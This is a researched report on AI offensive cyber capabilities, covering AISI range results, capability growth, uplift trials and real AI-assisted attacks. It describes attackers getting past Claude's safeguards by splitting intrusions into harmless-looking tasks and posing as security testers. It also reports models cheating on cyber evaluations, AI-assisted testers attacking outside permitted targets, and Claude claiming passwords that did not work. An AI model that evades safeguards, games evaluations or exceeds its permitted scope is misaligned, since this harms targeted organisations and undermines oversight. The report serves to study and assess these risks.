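| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |
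| December | Claude Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The April and May intervals for Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%, so any single success rate in that range would be compatible with both results. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would have six or more of those nine successes by luck about 18% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these twenty runs don't prove it. The first success on Cooling Tower also suggests an improvement.

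The finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 are "comparable" on Doing Life is also weak, because it rests on 3 successes in 10 attempts against 2 in 10. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be much better or clearly worse. The Zero Energy result is far stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which luck can't reasonably explain, and even the lower end of the interval for its success rate is 76%.

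These intervals account only for chance variation between runs on the same range, not for differences between the range and a real company's network.

### How fast is the time horizon growing?

Success rates are hard to compare over several years, because old models fail all the tasks and new ones solve them all. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that with 2.5 million tokens it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

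To get this figure, AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate would be 80%. This length is the model's time horizon. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 4.7 months.

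Over a year, a doubling time of 4.7 months produces much more growth than one of 8 months. At the slower pace, there are 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 doublings in a year, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. At the faster pace, there are 12 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2.55 doublings, and the factor is 2^2.55, or about 5.9. If a model has a 16-minute horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of 45 minutes at the slower pace and a little over an hour and a half at the faster pace. After two years, the horizon would be about two hours at the slower pace and nine hours at the faster pace.

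Other groups have found similar growth rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from data on software engineering tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Lyptus Research tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's growth rate can be compared with AISI's, but its time horizons can't be compared directly because it used a 50% success rate. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

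The method no longer works well for the most worrying models because they can solve even AISI's longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. AISI can therefore say that these models' horizons are long, but not how long. The cap of 2.5 million tokens also lowers scores, but AISI keeps it partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI has found that raising such caps changes both how capable models look and how fast the frontier appears to move.

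### Was Mythos a jump?

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break from the trends or the start of a faster one.

Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June that there had been no sudden jump in AI capabilities. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. Meserole also said the number of unknown vulnerabilities discovered by AI had grown steadily,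 from one in a widely used database in 2024 to 15 found by researchers at Berkeley in spring 2025 and roughly 20 found by Google that summer.

The first argument has a weakness, because scores on the test can't go above 100%, which leaves little room for a jump to show. The test also measures programming rather than hacking. The vulnerability counts are more relevant, but they don't obviously support him. Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days within a few weeks in April 2026, which a simple extension of the rise from one to twenty would not predict. But such counts also depend on how much software people search and how much they spend, so they are a poor measure of a model's ability, whether or not they appear to support him.

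The Forum's members also have an interest in the answer, because there is less reason to rush through emergency rules if the new capabilities arrived when expected. Meserole said that the threat was real and that policymakers should have seen it coming.

The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and called it a major advance. The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

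Both sides could be partly right, because steady progress on single steps can produce a jump in complete attacks. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has an independent 87% chance of getting through each, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time (0.87³² ≈ 0.01). At 96% per step it succeeds 27% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 52% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry, but the actual scores have the same pattern. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, while the number of complete attacks, which is what matters to a company under attack, went from none to three.

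Later results make it less likely that the break was a one-off. AISI designed Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

If a company keeps its model on its own computers, it can monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, people can run copies privately and remove the safeguards. Defenders can therefore use the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones to estimate how long they have before anyone can use today's best capabilities without supervision.

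AISI measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on capture-the-flag tasks, a lag of four months. On cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months, but AISI treats this figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the frontier model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open model can.

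The lag matters more because the trailing models are cheaper to run. A full attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, but an attacker with a hundred poorly protected targets may still prefer it at that price. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

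CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, evaluated models from DeepSeek and Z.ai before working with AISI to assess Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. They published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and checks whether it can develop a complete working exploit. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. It helps that the finding was joint, because an American agency that judges Chinese competitors to be behind may be suspected of national bias, though a British partner only partly removes that suspicion.

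By December, open models had reached the level of June's best models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that open models' lag has broadly held while the capability available to everyone has risen. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted defenders, which gave them a lead of about five months on this measure.

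If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open model could solve Zero Energy between March and June 2027. The date could be earlier, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved it. This is an extrapolation from very few models, and AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

### What do the test networks leave out?

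In April AISI listed several ways its ranges were easier than real targets. The ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software. Models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and they already had access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

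Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, removed some of these limits. It had automated protection and no planted route. But no people or AI systems were watching for the attack and responding to it, so the range did not test the models against active defenders. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence. A typical run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team time to disconnect a machine or change a password, but the test could not establish whether the team would notice the attack in time. The lack of defenders does make the range more realistic for the many organisations that have nobody watching at night.

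Zorz listed further caveats from AISI's technical report. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting after an attacker has gained a foothold. The result is good evidence about lateral movement but much weaker evidence about initial access. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

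Other differences made the range harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to trick. The network had none of the old, forgotten systems that real companies often have. It also had no cloud services, which could help or hinder an attacker. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which requires a different kind of study.

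Tests by Irregular, a private evaluator, come a little closer to measuring whether a model can avoid detection. Some of its short challenges involve evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of all 22 short challenges at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Solving a challenge at least once is a lenient standard for stealth, because an intruder who first evades detection on the fifth try has already been detected four times. In separate tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest, which Irregular calls "Elite".

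Cheating can also make models look better than they are. A model may find the flag in a badly protected file, or look up a published solution, without doing any hacking. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited each record (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from another benchmark, Cybench, though that is a share of all logs, while Dreadnode's figure is a share of successes only.

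This problem affects old public benchmarks most, because their solutions are online. Zero Energy was new and had no internet connection, so the models could not look up a published answer. Shortcuts inside the range were still possible, and the router mistake was one. An attacker would use such a mistake too, so it is more a reason to doubt that the network was as secure as AISI intended than a form of cheating.

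The UK government does not treat test scores as a direct measure of danger. *When AI leaves the lab*, its June 2026 post about trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, warns that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use. The warning applies equally to attackers and to defenders who hope to find flaws with a high-scoring model.

### Who decides what the testers can see?

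AISI needs a developer's help to test a closed model before release or without safeguards, and its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. Meserole testified that the channels between many developers and the US government, including CAISI, were also voluntary.

This affects what the public learns, even if every published number is right. AISI could report the higher Mythos scores in May because it had received a newer version. Its first Zero Energy results covered only OpenAI's models, and it said it expected to test other companies' models later. When it published a result for an Anthropic model, that model was six months old. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's models were far ahead at hacking, even though nobody had published a test of Anthropic's best model on the same range.

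Companies can also limit the time available for testing. According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. A few days are enough for a dozen 15-hour runs in parallel, but leave little time to fix a problem such as a misconfigured router and start again.

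Still, the arrangement provides an outside check on a company's own report. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other criteria, it can devise and carry out new attacks end to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating itself. AISI then reported that its results supported the rating, and described the router mistake, the missing defenders and the disabled security feature in enough detail for outsiders to debate them. OpenAI had an incentive to make its model look powerful, but also a reason to avoid a rating that brings tighter restrictions, so the check is useful whether one suspects the company of overstating or understating the model's capability.

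Governments without such relationships have less information about the models. The Decoder reported that in the spring Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from China and apparently from the European Union, while OpenAI approached the EU about early access to a cyber version of GPT-5.5. European agencies that wanted to assess Mythos Preview at that point had to rely largely on what Anthropic and AISI chose to publish.

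## Does AI help unskilled attackers, or mainly skilled ones?

AISI mostly tests models on their own, so its results don't show whether skilled or unskilled attackers gain more from using them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). In its annual review in November, the NCSC put more weight on attackers who are already capable, judging it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier for skilled operators, as Constantin reported in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026).

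### How both claims can be true

A lower skill barrier adds new attackers, while a multiplier does nothing for a person who starts from zero.

Imagine 10,000 people who would like to break into company networks. Only 100 of them know how, and each of these experts completes ten attacks a year, which makes 1,000 attacks. If AI makes the experts three times as productive, they complete 3,000. If it also lets one in ten of the other 9,900 people complete a single attack, that adds 990. The number of successful attackers has risen from 100 to 1,090, and about nine in ten of them are beginners. But the experts account for 2,000 of the 2,990 extra attacks. An agency that counts people would say that the barrier has fallen, and an agency that counts attacks would say that skilled operators gain most. (All of these figures are invented.)

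Neither count covers how good the best attacks are. For a school that reuses its passwords, the risk depends mainly on how many people can mount a simple attack. A defence contractor with good security has more to fear from one expert who uses AI to find a zero-day. Either risk can grow without the other. In May 2025 the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt publicly available models. Simple attacks could still rise sharply under that forecast.

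### Trials with beginners

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them could use AI. The participants attempted three chains of hacking challenges, with each chain representing a complete attack. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

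On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. The group sizes and completion rates in this example are assumptions, chosen to match the reported differences. Suppose 38% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 novices without it. The 95% margin of error on that 18-point difference is 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62/40 + 0.20 × 0.80/40), or about 19 points, so the true uplift could be anything from roughly zero to 37 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because each group's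 estimate has its own error. If 65% of 40 technical participants with AI finished, compared with 60% of 40 without it, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a margin of about 29 points. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helped novices, and weaker evidence that it helped them more than technical participants.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small case study of a newcomer to hacking competitions, similarly describes AI as helping mainly by giving the learner structure and direction. For defenders, this suggests that some people who would have given up in the first hour will now keep trying.

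Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. Because the comparison leaves out people who didn't finish, it would understate the time AI saved if AI helped some slow participants finish.

Safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-ups. An attacker with an open-weight model that never refuses would not lose that time. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial chatbots with their safeguards on, which is less than a determined criminal could get.

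*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested simpler attacks. A script kiddie is a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's code. In the experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either code from mid-2025 models or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. A separate analysis of the effect on each task found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

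This result is compatible with RAND's, because counting steps picks up partial progress that a count of finished attacks misses. A novice who gets one step further may still be far from completing the attack. Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained most, with those below the 60th percentile closing 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain could be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one task partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next one anyway.

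### Do experts gain speed instead?

Experts rarely take part in such trials. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers 41 participants in a live competition, of whom only three counted as experts and twelve had no expertise. Three people are too few to show how AI affects experts in general.

A commercial competition provides a larger sample. In November 2025 Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and sells security training, let teams using human-supervised AI agents compete against teams without AI on 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge.

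| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.8 times | about 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI teams' advantage over human teams in challenges solved shrinks as teams get better, while their advantage in speed grows. This is consistent with AI helping beginners do things they lack the skill to do alone and helping experts work faster. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

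However, the company did not assign AI at random. Teams that knew how to set up an AI agent in 2025 may have been better or more motivated to begin with, which would inflate the advantage at every level. The top row also depends on very low human success rates. On easy challenges, for example, 20.1% of AI teams and 5.9% of human teams succeeded, a ratio of more than three but a difference of only 14 percentage points. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, the bottom row is based on six AI teams. The company also profits when employers conclude that their staff need training in AI. The pattern is plausible, but this kind of competition cannot show that AI caused it.

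*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-controlled experiment on penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers sorted 40 participants into 20 pairs, matched mainly by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network. Experts gave each confirmed finding one to eight points based on how serious it was.

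| | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted targets | 505 in total | 8 in total | 73 |

The person with AI outscored the partner without it in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 participants broke into the outer, internet-facing part of the network, but 13 of the 20 people with AI got further in, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this wide would appear only about three times in a thousand (treating the participants as independent). This is much stronger evidence than RAND had, and it concerns the stage after the first break-in, where the NCSC had expected AI to help least.

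With this model, AI raised the average score a great deal, but the highest individual score came from a participant working without AI. The participants without AI also made 16 discoveries that nobody with AI made, 11 of them rated high or critical.

The pairing makes the two groups comparable, but it does not by itself show whether beginners or veterans gained more. The participants had to supply some of the judgement. They stepped in 1,131 times, about 57 times each, and in nearly half of those cases told the model what to do next. The largest share came after the first break-in, when the attacker has to decide where to go. Someone who does not know what to look for inside a company network would probably give worse directions.

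AI also made the participants less careful. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked something outside the permitted targets, compared with two of those without it. Real criminals have no permitted targets to stay within, but each unnecessary action gives a security team another chance to notice the attack.

Penetration testers seem to agree that skill still matters. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95% had used AI tools for this work in the previous year. Only 38% of those who answered the question thought AI could handle the stage after the first break-in with little or no human help. Criminals with similar skills can buy the same tools, so there is little reason to think skilled attackers have been slower to adopt them.

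### Why a solo score cannot replace a trial with people

A model's solo score can overstate or understate what people can achieve with its help. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the AI agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it did not reach the internal network, while 65% of the people using it did. The agent made only one solo run, though. If it also had a 65% chance of reaching the network, it would fail 35% of the time, so this one failure doesn't prove that people made the difference.

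In the RAND trial, models were of little use to beginners who had to copy advice from a chatbot and carry it out themselves. RAND repeated the challenges a few months later with AI agents, which can run commands directly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only to deal with programs that had frozen.

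Participants with chatbots had mostly failed to solve the harder challenges in eight hours. The contrast shows that findings about uplift can quickly go out of date. It also shows that the way people use a model matters, since an agent does not need a user who can follow its instructions.

Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves rather than giving them to novices, but concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same. That is reasonable for a self-contained challenge, where the user has no decisions to make after the first request. It is less well supported for real attacks, in which a novice also has to choose a target, stay hidden and make money from the result. RAND acknowledged that the challenges also had no active defenders. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every success started from scratch.

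The software around a model also matters. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on their own against a defended network. All but one broke in, but only Claude Mythos could complete the whole attack reliably. A weaker Claude Sonnet model performed about as well as Mythos when the testers gave it a harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. Booz Allen sells cyber services and calls for the United States to build up its offensive capabilities, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, the finding about harnesses is relevant to who gains from AI, because once a skilled person has built a good harness, any number of unskilled people can use it. Trials that give novices only a chatbot don't test this.

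An ideal uplift study would assign AI at random to people at several skill levels, including real experts. At each level, it would compare how often people completed an attack with and without AI, and record how long they took and how often defenders noticed. People without AI would have search engines and the usual hacking tools, as real attackers do. Participants with AI would get a current model, with and without safeguards, and the best harness available. They would have weeks to practise and would face a defended network. RAND recommends concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help could quickly produce many more successful attacks.

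Such a study would need far more people than anyone has recruited so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about this many participants:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a rise from 20% to 38%, a study would need 7.84 × 0.396 ÷ 0.0324, or about 96 people with AI and 96 without. Under the same assumed rates as before, it would need about 400 people in each of four groups, or 1,600 in all, to show that novices gain 13 percentage points more than technical people. Recruiting hundreds of experts with more than ten years' experience is hard.

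Trials with people also take so long that the models tested can be outdated by the time the results are published. RAND used models from August 2025 or earlier and published its trial in late May 2026. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon would have roughly quadrupled over that period. A trial with 1,600 participants would take even longer. Agencies can therefore get current results for models working alone, but so far they have no careful study of people using current models.

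### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Reports of real attacks lack a control group, but they cover actual attackers and targets. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded.

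The attackers had built software that split an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave these to copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own. The attackers also told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. In later tests by Che and colleagues, models also rarely refused harmful work that came in small steps.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours searching for a weakness, writing an exploit and exploring the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of attention, one person could supervise six intrusions at once.

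Anthropic derived the 80 to 90% figure from the volume and pattern of requests, so it measures how much of the activity the AI carried out. Humans may have made the hardest decisions in the remaining minutes. The figure also covers only tactical work, which does not include designing the system.

Claude made mistakes that an inexperienced operator might not have caught. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

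Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks of this kind. The campaign is weak evidence for that, since a well-resourced professional group ran it. But the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and built the software that connected them. Anyone who obtained similar software would already have much of that work done.

### A low-skilled attacker in 55 countries

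Amazon found a case that better fits the claim that AI lowers the barrier for unskilled attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, that broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium.

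The attacker got in through management pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write the tools. AWS thought that the amount of software would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

The attacker moved from the firewalls into the networks behind them. At several organisations, the attacker took over the system that manages all user accounts and targeted backups, a common preparation for ransomware. In its 2024 table, the NCSC expected AI to give novices no help with lateral movement. This case raises some doubt about that grade but does not refute it, because the attacker was not a complete beginner and relied heavily on well-known tools.

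AWS found that the attacker's attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks largely failed. When a target had installed security fixes or closed the relevant connections, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. The AI wrote technically correct plans, but the attacker could not adapt them when something unexpected happened. So AI greatly increased the number of victims without making the attacker an expert. In early 2026, a company could still protect itself well by being somewhat harder to attack than others.

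That may change as models do more of the adapting themselves. The FortiGate attacker failed at debugging and trying another route, but nine months later OpenAI's models managed that kind of task unaided in AISI's hardest range.

### Has the skill gap disappeared?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, breaches by people affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters, and an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits. CyberScoop summarised the findings as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

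The undergraduates are the best example for that conclusion, because developing exploits used to be specialist work. But students can be very good hackers despite their age. Showing that the gap had closed would also require comparing them with the best state hackers, who have AI too and are the least likely to do their most sensitive work on an American company's servers. It is safer to conclude only that some people outside governments can now do things that previously required a specialist team.

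State groups are also adopting the new methods. Booz Allen mentions reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country. If states gain speed while criminals gain new abilities, criminals could come closer to states in the kinds of attack they can carry out but fall further behind in the number of targets they can handle.

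A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to produce offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the data, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This shows what misusers commonly ask for, but not whether the malware worked or whether they could have written it without AI.

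### What do companies see?

Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how attackers use Claude, but it thinks the espionage campaign probably reflects how they use other frontier models too. The FortiGate attacker used at least two AI providers, so no single provider could have seen the whole operation.

Victims usually see even less evidence of AI use. AWS learned that the attacker had used AI because the attacker left plans, victim files and source code on a publicly readable server. The code had typical signs of machine authorship, such as comments that only repeated the name of the function below them. From inside a victim's network, the attack would have looked like someone guessing passwords and running widely used security tools. Incident records therefore probably undercount AI use.

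Careless attackers are also easier to catch. Suppose, using invented rates, that equal numbers of novices and experts misuse a model, and the company detects one in five novices but only one in fifty experts. It would find ten novices for every expert and might conclude that AI mostly helps beginners. Choosing which cases to publish can skew the picture the other way, because a company is more likely to write about a spy agency than about a teenager whose attack failed. Anthropic cautions that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse.

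Companies also have a commercial interest in what they publish. Their cases are still good evidence that certain things have happened, but they don't reliably show how often those things happen or which attackers benefit most.

### The NCSC's incident figures

Incident counts come closer to measuring how often attacks happen, although the NCSC sees only the cases that reach it. Constantin reports the NCSC's figures for the year to 31 August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives those for the year before.

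| Year to 31 August | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

A 6% rise in reports is smaller than one might expect if AI had brought many new attackers by the summer of 2026, but attacks could have risen much more than reports did. A small firm whose files a beginner has locked may never contact a national agency, and nobody reports an attack they have not noticed.

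The fall in nationally significant incidents, from 204 to 80, is harder to interpret. Earlier in 2026 Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had described the total as "fairly steady", according to TechRound. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, or the number may have fallen late in the year. Until the NCSC explains the discrepancy, the figures are not enough to conclude that serious attacks have become less common. The number had also more than doubled the year before, from 89 to 204, so even without AI a single year's change is a poor guide to the trend.

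New Zealand's figures have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *New Zealanders urged to take care* (2026), the country's NCSC states that reports fell slightly, from 1,164 in the first quarter of 2026 to 1,129 in the second, while incidents that needed specialist support rose from 77 to 92. The agency called this increase significant, but if such incidents occur independently at a constant rate, two quarters will typically differ by about 13 (the square root of 77 + 92), so a rise of 15 is well within normal variation.

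The NCSC also found that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws in systems open to the internet, stealing passwords and tricking employees. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways. This is good evidence that AI had not replaced the usual ways into a network by then, but almost no evidence of how many attackers had AI to help them, because the AI-assisted attacks that companies have described mostly used familiar methods too. The FortiGate campaign, for example, would count as a misuse of valid accounts. According to Martin, Horne said in November that the danger came from long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and use on a huge scale, rather than from AI inventing new kinds of attack.

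Skilled attackers still dominate some of the most serious cases. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports Horne as saying that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% were probably linked to states. A water company may therefore have more reason to worry about foreign intelligence services using AI than about beginners using it, while beginners may be the greater concern for a small business with an exposed firewall.

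These British figures end before September 2026, when the NCSC says the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began. The models that solved AISI's hardest range also came after the period the figures cover. The annual count therefore reflects what attackers did with the AI of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and a company that uses it to plan for 2027 would be relying on evidence from much weaker models.

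## How far does AI shorten the time from flaw to attack?

Attackers try to write an exploit before organisations install the fix, and AI can speed up both. It has already made finding flaws much faster, but there is far less evidence that it helps organisations install fixes sooner.

### The race, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that thousands of companies use. She reports it privately to the maintainers, who check that it is real, write a fix and test it. They usually release the fix and disclose the flaw on the same day. From then on, attackers try to write an exploit while companies try to install the fix. This order can change if a criminal finds the flaw first or somebody leaks the details before the fix is ready.

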